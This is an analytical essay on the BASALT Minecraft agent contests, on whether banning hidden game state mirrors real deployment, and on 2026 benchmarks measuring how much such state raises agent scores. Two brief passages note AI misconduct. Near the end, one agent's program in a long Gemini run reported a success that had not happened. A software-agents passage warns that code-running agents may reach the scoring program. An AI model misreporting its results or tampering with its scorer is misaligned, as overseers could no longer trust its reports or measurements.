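$$\frac{100 \times 0.001}{100 \times 0.001 + 0.999} = 0.09.$$

The agent pours water about 90 times as often as a person would. voggite added some hand-written knowledge to keep the agent's behaviour in order, treating certain actions as triggers. Pouring water, for example, made the agent start climbing down to take the picture. Ishida, who built the entry, reports in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) that it made a waterfall in many of its runs. Its waterfall score was the second highest of any team.

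KAIROS returned in 2022 with an entirely different agent. People compared videos of the agent's attempts, and a reward model attached to VPT learned from their choices. The agent then trained on both that reward and the demonstrations, using obsidian's IQ-Learn for the latter. One penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the recorded actions, and another from changing too much in one round. Another team, KABasalt, also worked on a reward model trained on human preferences, and spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software.

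| 2022 entry | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
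| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random keys | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

In their text, Milani and colleagues give GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but its four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91, so the 2.09 is probably wrong.

GoUp finished 1.05 above the baseline and 1.44 below the weaker of the two people. Most of its lead over the other teams came from waterfalls and houses, where scripts did the building. It didn't lead on caves, despite having labelled thousands of images of them. In BEDD, Milani and colleagues found that GoUp's agent was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves, and suspect that the detector then failed to recognise the caves.

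KAIROS and KABasalt both finished below the cloned baseline, but by margins too small to mean much. Both won research prizes, which the contest's advisers awarded for the teams' ideas. Milani and colleagues single out KAIROS as a team that followed the intent of the contest even though this lowered its ranking.

### Why did scripts beat learned rewards?

One reason is that comparisons provide information slowly. The judges of the 2022 contest took a little over five minutes per comparison, so ten hours of live feedback would yield fewer than 120 comparisons for all four tasks. In the same time, a person labelling one image per second would produce 36,000 labels. People can compare short clips much faster, but a clip of a few seconds seldom shows whether a pen will end up with two animals in it.

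A label is also easier to use than a comparison between videos. A script can act as soon as it receives the label "this is a cave." If the feedback is "Video A is better," it takes further training to work out which of several thousand ticks made the video better and to find actions that produce more of the same. Teams had at most four days of training on one older graphics processor, shared among four tasks. Reinforcement learning on a large model such as VPT is slow, so these limits probably hurt KAIROS and KABasalt more than they hurt GoUp.

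Scripts also let teams replace a vague goal with one they could check. KAIROS's 2021 classifier had a label called "good waterfall view", but labellers only had to check that water was in view. The agent still won the waterfall task by a wide margin, because most of its rivals weren't making waterfalls. While agents are this weak, a program that reliably does the basic part of a task will beat one that is still learning what people find beautiful. GoUp's agent shows the limit of this approach, since it often made waterfalls but photographed them badly.

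The contests are weaker evidence about learned rewards than the rankings suggest, because neither retrospective reports a team training the same agent with and without a reward learned from human judgements. NotYourRL made the closest comparison, but its judgements came from rules rather than people. The results are better evidence about cloning, which did worse than scripts both in KAIROS's own test and on the 2022 leaderboard.

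These results also bear on the BASALT lead organiser's doubts about hand-written behaviour. Entries that combined scripts with a learned policy for walking won twice, but they didn't do the tasks as well as a person, and each new task would need new scripts.

### Results since the contests

Ryu and colleagues returned to the four tasks in October 2026 with a system called Mirror, which splits the agent in two. A video planner looks at what the agent has seen so far and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, as if a skilled player were in control. A second network works out which keys and mouse movements would turn that video into reality. In symbols,

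$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim V(\,\cdot \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, \hat{o}_{t+1}),$$

where $P$ is the planner, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ the image it proposes and $V$ the second network.

The planner learned from 2,946 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then from the BASALT demonstrations, using only the video and no record of which keys the players had pressed. The second network started with no knowledge of the controls and learned from the agent's own play, by predicting which action had led from one image to the next. Five hours of play per task were enough, with no reward.

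This gives the agent a way to learn rare actions. Suppose it reaches a good spot but doesn't know how to pour. The planner generates a video of water flowing from the bucket, but the agent presses the wrong keys and nothing happens. The planner then generates much the same video again. Because the agent's actions include random noise, it eventually presses the right button and the water appears, which gives the second network an example of what that button does. Pouring also leaves water in view for many images afterwards, so a video model is probably much less likely to miss it than a model that predicts key presses.

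Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with recordings from the 2022 contest and with several later Minecraft agents. They used 11 worlds per task, so each world accounts for about nine percentage points.

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror, learning from its own play | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, learning from recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
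| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT with cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four later agents that take instructions, STEVE-1, GROOT, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, found caves in 36 to 45 percent of the worlds and failed at the other three tasks. Ryu and colleagues write in their abstract that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. This is true for caves, but the version that learns from its own play ties with GoUp on waterfalls, and GoUp is ahead on pens and houses. GoUp's 2022 scripts succeed 45 percent of the time on average across the four tasks, compared with 30 percent for that version of Mirror.

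Ryu and colleagues also describe Mirror as the first method, to their knowledge, to complete the waterfall task by learned behaviour alone, without classifiers or scripted actions. In 2021, obsidian's agent may already have done this, since it learned to stay by the waterfall it had made and end the episode, though it played through the older interface. Their comparison doesn't include obsidian or voggite, which combined learning with hand-written triggers.

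Ryu and colleagues' measure of success is easier to meet than the contest's task descriptions. An agent passes FindCave by entering a cave or ravine, whether or not it then ends the episode. It passes MakeWaterfall if it pours the water and has the waterfall in view in the last image, however dull the picture, and Mirror could reach that image by running out of time. BEDD calls for human judges, who might rank the same videos differently. On the house task in 2022, judges gave GoUp a rating of 1.11, less than half of either human player's, although by Ryu and colleagues' count it built a house in 10 of the 11 worlds.

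## Does forbidding access to game state make the test more like real deployment?

BASALT's organisers banned access to hidden game state for the sake of realism. GoUp's programmers therefore had to work out from an image which way their agent was facing, although the game held the exact angle in memory. Shah and colleagues wrote in the 2021 proposal that the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems, and that they wanted to match this as closely as possible. They made an exception for hidden game state because they saw no equivalent in real applications.

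### The argument for the rule

Rohin Shah argued along these lines:

1. A deployed system can't read off the state of the physical world.
2. A method that needs such a reading therefore won't work in deployment.
3. BASALT should reward methods that would work in deployment, so it should forbid entrants to read the state.

Any software that deals with reality has imperfect knowledge of it, as the essay *tragedies of reality* (2024) puts it. Robots generally lack the true state because their sensors are noisy and their field of view is limited, according to *ADEPT* (2025), a robotics paper on generating training environments. Engineers can add instruments, such as a sensor for the angle of a door hinge, but each measures only a few things, whereas Minecraft's memory holds everything in the loaded world.

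Whether a method that reads hidden game state fails in deployment depends on when it needs that state. A privileged policy needs it every time it acts, and nobody can supply it outside the simulator, so the policy can't run as designed. There is therefore a very strong argument that forbidding access to hidden state during play makes the test more like real deployment.

The argument is weaker for training. A policy trained with the village flag still needs only images when it acts, so it could run on a machine with a camera. The argument rules out this use of hidden state only if people who build real systems have no simulator to read from. Shah and colleagues do write that in real applications "we usually do not have a perfect simulator". Robotics is a good place to check this claim about how people build AI systems.

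### Robots trained on hidden state

Roboticists often train policies with information that the finished robot won't have. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. One gives the simulator's full state to a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and isn't needed after training. The other trains a teacher policy on the full state, then trains a student policy to imitate the teacher from sensor readings.

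In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) used a teacher to train a humanoid robot to open doors. Their system, DoorMan, learned in three phases, all in simulation.

They first trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. The simulator gave it the exact position of the door relative to its body and of the handle relative to its hands, along with the contact forces on its hands. The rewards also came from hidden state. While the robot was opening the door, for example, one term was proportional to

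$$10\,\dot\theta + \frac{\min(\theta,\, 90^\circ)}{90^\circ},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the hinge and $\dot\theta$ is how fast it is opening. A door held still at 90 degrees pays twice as much as one held at 45. Xue and colleagues also saved snapshots of the simulation whenever a robot reached a new stage, such as gripping the handle, and started later attempts from them. Without the snapshots training failed, because clumsy early grasps brought penalties and the teacher learned to avoid the handle.

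The student was trained next, and it received only the camera image and readings from the robot's own body. The student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher, which had access to the true state, supplied the action it would have taken at each step, and the student learned to copy that action. This method, called DAgger, trains the student on situations that its own mistakes lead to, which recordings of a competent teacher would seldom contain. Even so, the student's success rate plateaued at 50 to 70 percent, compared with 80 to 90 percent for the teacher.

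In the last phase the student practised by itself, mainly for a reward that recorded only whether it had succeeded. The training compared attempts within a group. If attempt $i$ earned $R_i$, its advantage was

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and training made the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two attempts out of ten succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each success has an advantage of 2 and each failure −0.5. If all ten fail, the group offers nothing to learn from, which is why the student needed the teacher first. Its success rate rose to between 81 and 86 percent, depending on the kind of door. It also learned to keep the handle in view, which the teacher never had to do because it always knew where the handle was.

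On real doors it had not seen in training, DoorMan succeeded 83 percent of the time. Expert operators steering the same robot through a headset and hand controllers succeeded 80 percent of the time, and beginners 60 percent. DoorMan's lead over the experts is small. BASALT's rule would have forbidden all three phases of its training, including the last, because the simulator supplied the success signal. But the robot worked without access to the hidden state, so methods trained on hidden state don't always fail in deployment.

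### Who has a simulator?

A defender of the rule can reply that DoorMan depended on a very good simulator. *PTLD* (2026), a paper on robot hands with a sense of touch, says that training a student from a privileged teacher in this way requires a simulator that reproduces both the hidden state and the readings of the real sensors. For DoorMan, Xue and colleagues had to generate doors with varying sizes, weights, handles, latches and hinges, and light them with more than 5,000 backgrounds.

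For some tasks, nobody can simulate what people want. The hinge angle mostly captures what a person wants when they ask a robot to open a door, but no variable in a physics engine records whether a room is tidy enough for the person who lives in it. A simulator could include a model of that person's judgement, but somebody would have to build it from the person's feedback. BASALT was designed to study how to learn from such feedback.

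This is a good reply for the waterfall and the village house, but less good for the animal pen, where much of the task resembles the door. It also changes the case for the rule. BASALT's entrants have a perfect simulator of Minecraft, because the game itself is one. Banning its hidden state from training makes them work as if they had no simulator, so that the game can stand in for tasks where nobody has one. That is a sensible way to design a benchmark, even if methods trained on hidden state can transfer.

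Privileged training also has a weakness. According to the robotics textbook, exact imitation may be impossible if the teacher relies on a fact that the student can't infer from its observations. For example, a teacher that knows the true state walks directly to the diamond ore behind the stone wall and never has to search for it. A student that copies this teacher learns only to guess the direction, not to dig a search tunnel.

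Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, measured how much such copying can hurt performance. They trained one robot arm policy by distillation, in which a student learns to copy a privileged teacher, and another, DRIFT, by rewarding the camera-based policy directly. Both had the same network design and computing budget.

| Task | DRIFT, simulated | DRIFT, real arm | Distilled, simulated | Distilled, real arm |
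|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Insert a peg | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% |

The two policies perform similarly in simulation but very differently on the real arm, at least on the two harder tasks. Each real-world figure comes from only 20 or 30 attempts, but the gaps on those tasks are too large to explain by chance variation between attempts alone.

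The policy that learned from images did better, but this gives little support to BASALT's ban. DRIFT's critic used the simulator's hidden state throughout training, so BASALT would have disqualified DRIFT too. The distilled policies also had no equivalent of DoorMan's last phase, in which the student practised for itself and recovered much of the performance it had lost by copying. The experiment is evidence against stopping once the student has copied the teacher, but it provides little evidence of how robots would do if their designers never used hidden state.

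### Robots have more than a camera

A pixel-only interface is in one respect more restrictive than a robot's situation, because a robot can usually measure a good deal about its own body, even when it has little information about the room. DoorMan's student received its joint angles and how fast its body was turning. Marangola and colleagues gave their policies the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and, when the task involved gripping, the gripper's position. The robot hands in *PTLD* also sense touch.

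BASALT's 2022 agents received no direct information about their own bodies, not even which way they were facing. The 2021 interface returned the item in the agent's hand as well as the image, which arguably made the agent more like a robot that can sense what it is holding. A rule could allow agents to receive the angle of their own heads while still hiding the rest of the world.

### Agents that work in software

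The argument about the physical world doesn't carry over to an agent that books flights or edits spreadsheets, because a computer can often report its own state. An agent can read a description of a web page's structure as text. Many programs accept commands through an API, an interface meant for other programs. Operating systems also describe what is on the screen for screen readers. *Tactile* (2026), which presents a tool for controlling desktop programs, gives the example of a screenshot containing the word "Send". The image usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button, but the accessibility interface on a Mac can supply the control's role, name and state.

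For such an agent, being limited to pixels may be an artificial handicap. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends structured calls where they are adequate and the screen as a fallback. With the screen, an agent can still operate the many programs whose APIs are incomplete or inaccessible. Structured descriptions can also be wrong. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, notes that the structure of a web page may not match what the page currently shows.

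Screen-only agents used to perform so poorly that a pixel-only test would have been a poor measure of what software agents could do. OpenAI's first Computer-Using Agent scored 38.1 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, according to the review of AI agents. By September 2026, the best agents tested in *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) were scoring about 91 percent on 50 OSWorld tasks, using only screenshots. The reference score for people on the benchmark is 72.4 percent. These scores aren't directly comparable, since the recent one gives partial credit and OSWorld's maintainers have revised many tasks, but the improvement is far too large for those differences to explain.

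High scores on OSWorld reflect more than skill with buttons and menus. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found that about 15 percent of the tasks need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30 percent. Even an agent that sees only screenshots can work this way, because it can open a terminal and type commands.

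*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on the same 440 desktop tasks. One kind saw the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, and the other called ready-made commands for each program. The best screen agent completed 59.1 percent of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2 percent. Most of the command agent's failures came from missing or faulty commands, and when the researchers repaired these, its success rate rose to 69.3 percent. They used the scoring program to find out what was missing, so that figure is an upper limit on what better commands would achieve. Agents with structured access can therefore outperform agents that use the screen if the commands are complete and reliable enough.

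*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) found smaller differences. Its agents navigated buildings and picked out objects in scans and videos, using either on-screen controls or text commands. The two versions scored within four points of each other on all four tasks, and the on-screen version scored higher on two. Both versions offered the same operations, so the comparison mostly measures how much having to click lowers scores. It doesn't show what an agent would gain from information that the screen leaves out.

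Command-line agents still have an advantage in speed. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents on 343 tasks. Two screen agents passed 75.2 and 73.0 percent of the tasks, more than the command-line agent, but they took an average of 288 and 622 seconds per task, while the command-line agent took 141. A company might reasonably accept a few more failures to get tasks done faster.

The rule against extracting state suits software better than the pixel-only interface does, because the interface supplied to a software agent can return text. If a shopping agent will read page structure when customers use it, a realistic test should supply page structure but forbid the agent to query the shop's private database. Zhou and colleagues imposed similar rules on both groups, barring screen agents from running code and command agents from editing the output files directly. Such rules are also meant to protect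 the score, since agents that can run code may be able to reach the program that computes it.

Minecraft is also software, so an agent deployed there could have access to the game state. Shah and colleagues hoped that agents would eventually join public servers and help players with their projects, which is the deployment closest to the contest. Such an agent could run on Mineflayer, the bot library that reads the loaded terrain directly. Players might well object to a helper that sees ore through walls, and the proposal says that agents should respect each server's customs. But the reason for the ban would then be fair play, which has little to do with what a deployed system can read.

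### What stays unrealistic

*Safactory* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), a platform for testing agents, includes a Minecraft test on the grounds that an agent relying on first-person vision works in conditions closer to those of the physical world. This claim is fair, but Minecraft images differ from camera images in ways that forbidding access to hidden game state cannot fix.

The game draws some of its state on the screen. Rows of icons show the player's health and hunger, and a number beside each item shows how many the player has. An agent that learns to read them gets exact facts from pixels. A robot's camera image has no such display, so the robot's battery level has to come from another sensor.

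Minecraft's surfaces are also far more uniform than real ones. Blocks of a given type normally share a small set of textures and sit on a grid, so a detector trained in one world will usually work in another. Xue and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much easier this makes the problem. DoorMan's policy opened 5 to 20 percent of unfamiliar doors, depending on the type, when they trained it on plain grey doors, and 81 to 86 percent when they trained it with varied materials and lighting. KAIROS's 82,000 labelled images were enough for Minecraft's caves and animals, but a similar detector for real caves would have to handle much more variety.

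Failure in Minecraft has almost no consequences. An agent that drowns or walls itself in can call `reset` and start again in a fresh world, thousands of times if necessary. When a robot falls over, somebody has to pick it up and may have to repair it. The game also pauses until the agent chooses its next action, however long that takes, whereas DoorMan had to produce 50 actions a second while a spring-loaded door pushed back.

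### Which deployments does the rule resemble?

BASALT's conditions come closest to those of a system that senses its surroundings mainly through a camera and has to learn what somebody wants in a place nobody can simulate well, such as a household robot that tidies to its owner's taste. Its builders could teach it to grasp cups in simulation, using as much hidden state as they liked, but they would have to learn from the owner which cups to leave out. A ban on hidden state in training is realistic for learning the owner's preferences.

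The rule also resembles work on old or closed software that gives an agent only a screen. It is a poor model of training a robot to open doors or insert pegs, because developers can simulate the task and measure success, and would lose a useful tool if they trained without hidden state. It is an even worse model for agents whose software already reports its state through a documented interface. In all these cases, a fair test should still withhold during play any information the deployed system won't receive.

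## How much does hidden game state change an agent's score?

The contest results can't show how much hidden game state changes an agent's score, because entrants who followed the rules couldn't use it. Two benchmarks from 2026 give better evidence because they vary how much agents can find out about the game. Both test agents built on language models, which act by calling functions or writing short programs.

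BASALT's ban covered both facts outside the agent's view and visible facts that the agent would have to work out from the image. Of the two benchmarks, EviCraft measures the value of the unseen facts, while LiveCraft mostly measures the value of receiving visible facts as text and having easier controls.

### How a tool finds ore the agent never saw

A Minecraft server sends each player's computer whole columns of terrain, called chunks, from the bottom of the world to the top. The ordinary game draws only the surfaces in view. Mineflayer, the bot library, stores the same chunks and lets a program search them, so a command such as `mineBlock` can find ore behind a wall. Yi and colleagues read the published code of four agents that work this way. Three search within 32 blocks and one within 48, and none checks whether a wall is in between.

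Hidden game state can reach an agent in three ways. The system may put it in the model's input, for instance as a list of nearby blocks. The model may request it with a query. Or a tool may read it while carrying out an action, as `mineBlock` does. Developers have mostly restricted the first. MP5, one of the agents that Yi and colleagues examined, also restricts the second, because its planner gets information about the scene only by querying a second model about the current image. But the code that moves the agent still picks its targets from a grid of blocks copied from the game.

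Yi and colleagues call a system evidence-closed if the world can affect its decisions only through evidence the agent has obtained. Let $E_{0:t}$ be that evidence up to tick $t$: what the agent has seen or touched, its own position, health and inventory, and any images it asked for. If two worlds $x$ and $x'$ have produced the same evidence so far, then every decision $d_t$ must satisfy

$$P(d_t \mid E_{0:t}, x) = P(d_t \mid E_{0:t}, x').$$

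The decisions include the choices a tool makes and what it reports back. In the two worlds that differ only in whether the unseen ore lies straight ahead or to the left, a system whose `mineBlock` walks forward in one and left in the other isn't evidence-closed, even if its language model received identical text in both. The definition doesn't restrict the game's physics, so an agent can still walk into lava it hasn't noticed, and the burn then becomes evidence.

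EviCraft runs the agent as a separate program that can access the game only through a fixed set of calls, and the researchers choose which facts those calls may use. In the perception condition, a block counts as known once a straight line from the agent's eye reaches it within 64 blocks, or once the agent touches it. It stops counting as known if the agent doesn't see it again for 20 seconds. In the loaded condition, everything in the surrounding chunks counts as known, as it does for Mineflayer.

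To check that no hidden game state leaked, Yi and colleagues ran scripted scenes without any language model. In one, they sealed a diamond ore behind a wall at either of two sites. Under the perception condition the script found no ore at either site, and under the loaded condition it mined the ore at both. In another, a sheep moved after a wall had hidden it. The perception script headed for where it had last seen the sheep and failed, while the loaded script went to the new location and sheared the sheep.

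### What the six models scored

In EviCraft's survival task, an agent starts with nothing and has one hour of game time. The game clock stops while the model thinks. The agent's score is the value of the furthest milestone it reaches. The 22 milestones range from 10 points for a log to 300 for an active portal to the End, the dimension where the game's dragon lives. A diamond is worth 150.

Yi and colleagues tested six models in ten worlds, with five runs per model and world under each condition, or 600 runs altogether. For each world $w$ they averaged the five runs, and then took the mean difference between the conditions:

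$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{w=1}^{10} \left(\bar Y_{w,\text{loaded}} - \bar Y_{w,\text{perception}}\right).$$

| Model | Perception | Loaded | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 43.6 (36.4 to 50.8) |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 37.2 (30.8 to 44.2) |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 40.0 (33.0 to 46.6) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 32.2 (25.4 to 40.0) |
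| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 35.8 (24.6 to 49.6) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 10.0 (−0.4 to 23.2) |

The points don't fully reflect how much more often agents reached the diamond with loaded state. The three mid-sized Flash models reached it in 32 to 40 percent of runs under the perception condition and in 76 to 94 percent with loaded state.

Access to state also mattered more than the choice among the four best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest, led the Flash models by 15 to 18 points when all had to search. But each Flash model with loaded state beat Kimi without it, by 14 to 23 points. A leaderboard that mixed the two kinds of access could easily rank a weaker model first.

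The smallest model gained least, and its interval includes zero. It seldom got far enough for the location of a diamond to matter.

### Is the difference really due to hidden blocks?

Besides revealing what is behind walls, the loaded condition covers a different range from the perception condition and keeps what is nearby in the agent's observations, so Yi and colleagues changed one thing at a time. When they let agents in the perception condition see through walls and kept everything else the same, DeepSeek closed 93 percent of the gap between its two scores and GLM closed 96 percent. Halving the range of the loaded condition didn't shrink DeepSeek's advantage. Letting DeepSeek remember every block it had seen raised its perception score by only one point, well within the error.

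Doubling the time from one hour to two raised DeepSeek's perception score only from 139.6 to 147.0, about 30 points below its one-hour score with loaded state.

They also divided the survival task into eleven stages and gave DeepSeek the supplies for each, with 30 attempts per stage under each condition. In the five stages where nothing was hidden, such as making a stone pickaxe, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts by perception and 149 of 150 with loaded state. In the five where it had to find something, such as iron or a fortress, it succeeded in 41 of 150 by perception and 125 of 150 with loaded state. In the remaining stage, a fight against fireball-throwing monsters called blazes, loaded state raised successes only from 2 to 7 out of 30, because an agent that finds the blazes sooner still has to survive the fight.

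Thirty human volunteers tried the diamond stage with the same tools and the same record of perceived blocks, which they saw as a 3D picture instead of text. Twenty-two succeeded. DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts by perception and in all 30 with loaded state. The record was therefore usually enough for a person to find diamonds in time, although the picture may have made the task easier for the volunteers. The stage tests used a single world, so they are weaker evidence than the full runs of how large the effect is in other worlds.

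### Opening only the tools

In another experiment, the model's input and its queries stayed limited to what the agent had perceived, but the tools could read the loaded chunks. DeepSeek scored 165.6. The share of the original difference that it recovered was

$$R = \frac{165.6 - 139.6}{176.8 - 139.6} = 0.70,$$

with a 95 percent interval from 0.48 to 0.92. GLM recovered 0.98, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.21. GLM's figure doesn't mean that tools account for everything, however. With only its tools opened, it reached the diamond more often than in the fully loaded condition, but it reached obsidian, the next resource after the diamond pickaxe, less often.

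Much of the effect came from one function, which an agent can call to dig a tunnel until it reaches a target such as diamonds. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls, the function returned a target's coordinates before breaking any blocks. When Yi and colleagues limited only this lookup to perceived blocks, $R$ fell to 0.48.

A ban on showing hidden state to the model would have left most of DeepSeek's advantage in place. BASALT's broader ban applies to anything an entrant's code extracts from the game, so it would also cover the tunnelling function. BASALT also bans using hidden state in training, but EviCraft doesn't test that part of the ban because all six models were already trained.

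### The effect depends on the task

In EviCraft's other task, agents collect as many different kinds of item as they can in two hours of game time. An agent that finds no diamonds misses only the items that need them, and it can make up some of the loss with flowers and stone slabs. Loaded state raised the total by 12 to 37 percent for the five larger models. The number of items that depend on buried resources or the Nether, the hostile dimension where blazes live, rose by 27 to 93 percent. The number that need an animal, a monster or loot rose by 52 to 69 percent, and the number that drop from surface blocks rose by only 7 to 15 percent.

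By the same reasoning, access to hidden state would probably help a BASALT agent find a cave but do little to help it build a waterfall, because in that task the agent starts with a bucket of water in its inventory. Nobody has measured this on the BASALT tasks.

Even EviCraft's perception condition would break BASALT's rule, because it gives the agent the exact type and position of every visible block. It also lets the agent see in all directions. When Yi and colleagues narrowed DeepSeek's view to a 110-degree cone, its score fell by 12.8 points and it reached the diamond in only 10 percent of runs. An agent that had to recognise blocks in an image would presumably do even worse.

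### From a screen to text

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows agents only the game screen. In its main setting, the agent requests a screenshot, then holds keys, clicks or turns the camera. The game keeps running while the model computes its next action. Depending on the model, 14 to 44 seconds of game time pass between actions, which is long enough for a zombie to reach the agent.

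The default test has 29 tasks. Eight are survival stages, from gathering wood to fighting the dragon, each with its own starting supplies. Another is a ten-hour attempt to defeat the dragon, starting with nothing. The other 20 are maps made by players, such as mazes and obstacle courses.

In other settings, one of two sets of tools replaces the screen. With the Basic tools, an agent reads its surroundings as text and acts through functions such as "mine this block". The Macro tools add routines that travel long distances, collect a number of blocks or fight the dragon. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the four models tested, averaged 30.3 out of 100 on the survival stages when it used the screen, 51.2 with Basic tools and 98.9 with Macro tools.

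Neither increase in score isolates the effect of hidden state. The score rises from 30.3 to 51.2 with the Basic tools, but these keep a line-of-sight filter, so an agent using them can't see through rock. It rises to 98.9 with the Macro tools, the only ones that reveal buried ore, but these also automate much of the work.

The Basic tools change what the agent receives and how it acts. They also keep a map and notes, whereas a screen agent has to remember where it has been. Xie and colleagues separated observation from action in a series of runs on the survival stages with the world paused between calls:

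| What the agent receives | How it acts | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Screenshots and a text readout | Keyboard and mouse | 55.8 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Text | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 27.7 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Screenshots | Basic-tool actions | 32.6 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
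| Text | Basic-tool actions | 81.0 | 75.7 | 70.5 | 45.2 |

Replacing screenshots with text raised Claude's score by 0.2 points, and replacing the keyboard with tools lowered it by 5.8. Making both changes together raised it by 42.6, so Claude's gain can't be split into a fixed share from the observations and the rest from the actions. For GLM, switching to text alone produced nearly the whole gain.

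The way the tools work suggests why each change makes the other more useful. If the agent has a block's coordinates as text, it can pass them straight to a tool that mines the block. With a keyboard, it still has to turn the camera until the block is in the crosshairs. With tools and screenshots, it has to identify the block by naming a pixel, so misreading the image sends the tool to the wrong place.

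The text readout in the second row lists health, hunger, position, direction of view, the block in the crosshairs and the full inventory, which BASALT agents stopped receiving in 2022. Adding it raised all four scores, by between 2.3 and 17.4 points. Some of this information was already on the screen, but some, such as the coordinates, was new, so the gains reflect both easier reading and new information.

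Each average covers eight runs, one per stage, so a difference of a few points could be luck. In the runs that paired screenshots with tools, the screenshots showed a spectator's view with a makeshift status bar, which may have lowered Claude's scores.

GPT-6 Astra's screen scores are low partly because it ended all 16 of its screen-only stage runs itself, after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes allowed.

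Time pressure made a large difference too. Pausing the world raised Claude's average from 51.2 to 81.0 with Basic tools, but only from 30.3 to 38.4 when it played from the screen. The Macro tools helped much less on the player-made maps than on the survival stages, since a routine for collecting ore is little use on an obstacle course. On those maps, Claude averaged 28.4 with Basic tools and 39.6 with Macro tools in real time.

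### Scoring with state the agent can't see

A separate verifier program scores every LiveCraft run from the game's own record of the world, which the agent cannot access. EviCraft's scorer likewise receives the true state through a channel that the agent has no credentials to open. BASALT's organisers could have scored the animal pen task in a similar way.

LiveCraft's survival stages have 89 checks in total, and a stage's score is the percentage of its checks that the agent passes. Most checks read game statistics and achievements, such as whether the player has crafted an item or entered a dimension. On the player-made maps, the verifier may read which level of a maze the player has reached or how many waves of monsters they have survived.

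An exact check can still fail to measure whether an agent reached the goal. One stage asks agents to find a stronghold, an underground structure that contains the portal to the End. Three of the four models scored 50 on this stage by screen, but none of them reached a stronghold. They earned their points by crafting and throwing Eyes of Ender, items that fly towards the nearest stronghold. Conversely, Claude killed the dragon and scored 96.1 in one of the ten-hour runs, but Xie and colleagues didn't count the task as solved because three of the 76 checks remained unmet.

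### Two long runs

The best-known Minecraft results of 2026 are single long runs. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four of Google DeepMind's agents killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs, ran them through Mineflayer and read the text output, without ever seeing the screen. They died 605 times. The server's log confirms the win. This matters because one agent's program had earlier reported a success that hadn't happened.

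Faldor and colleagues list as one of the run's limitations that Mineflayer gave the agents information both about blocks behind solid rock and about the dragon's internal state. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's current behaviour phase number from that state, and they made it a rule to approach only when the dragon was perched.

But they found the stronghold by a method open to any player. An agent called janesick threw two Eyes of Ender from different places and worked out where their paths would cross. If $p_i$ is the starting point of throw $i$ and $u_i$ its direction, the crossing solves

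$$p_1 + t_1 u_1 = p_2 + t_2 u_2$$

for the distances $t_1$ and $t_2$. The answer was 1.3 kilometres from the agents' village and 43 metres from the real portal room. Even here Mineflayer helped, because janesick's program recorded each eye's exact position every 50 milliseconds, where a human player would judge the direction by sight.

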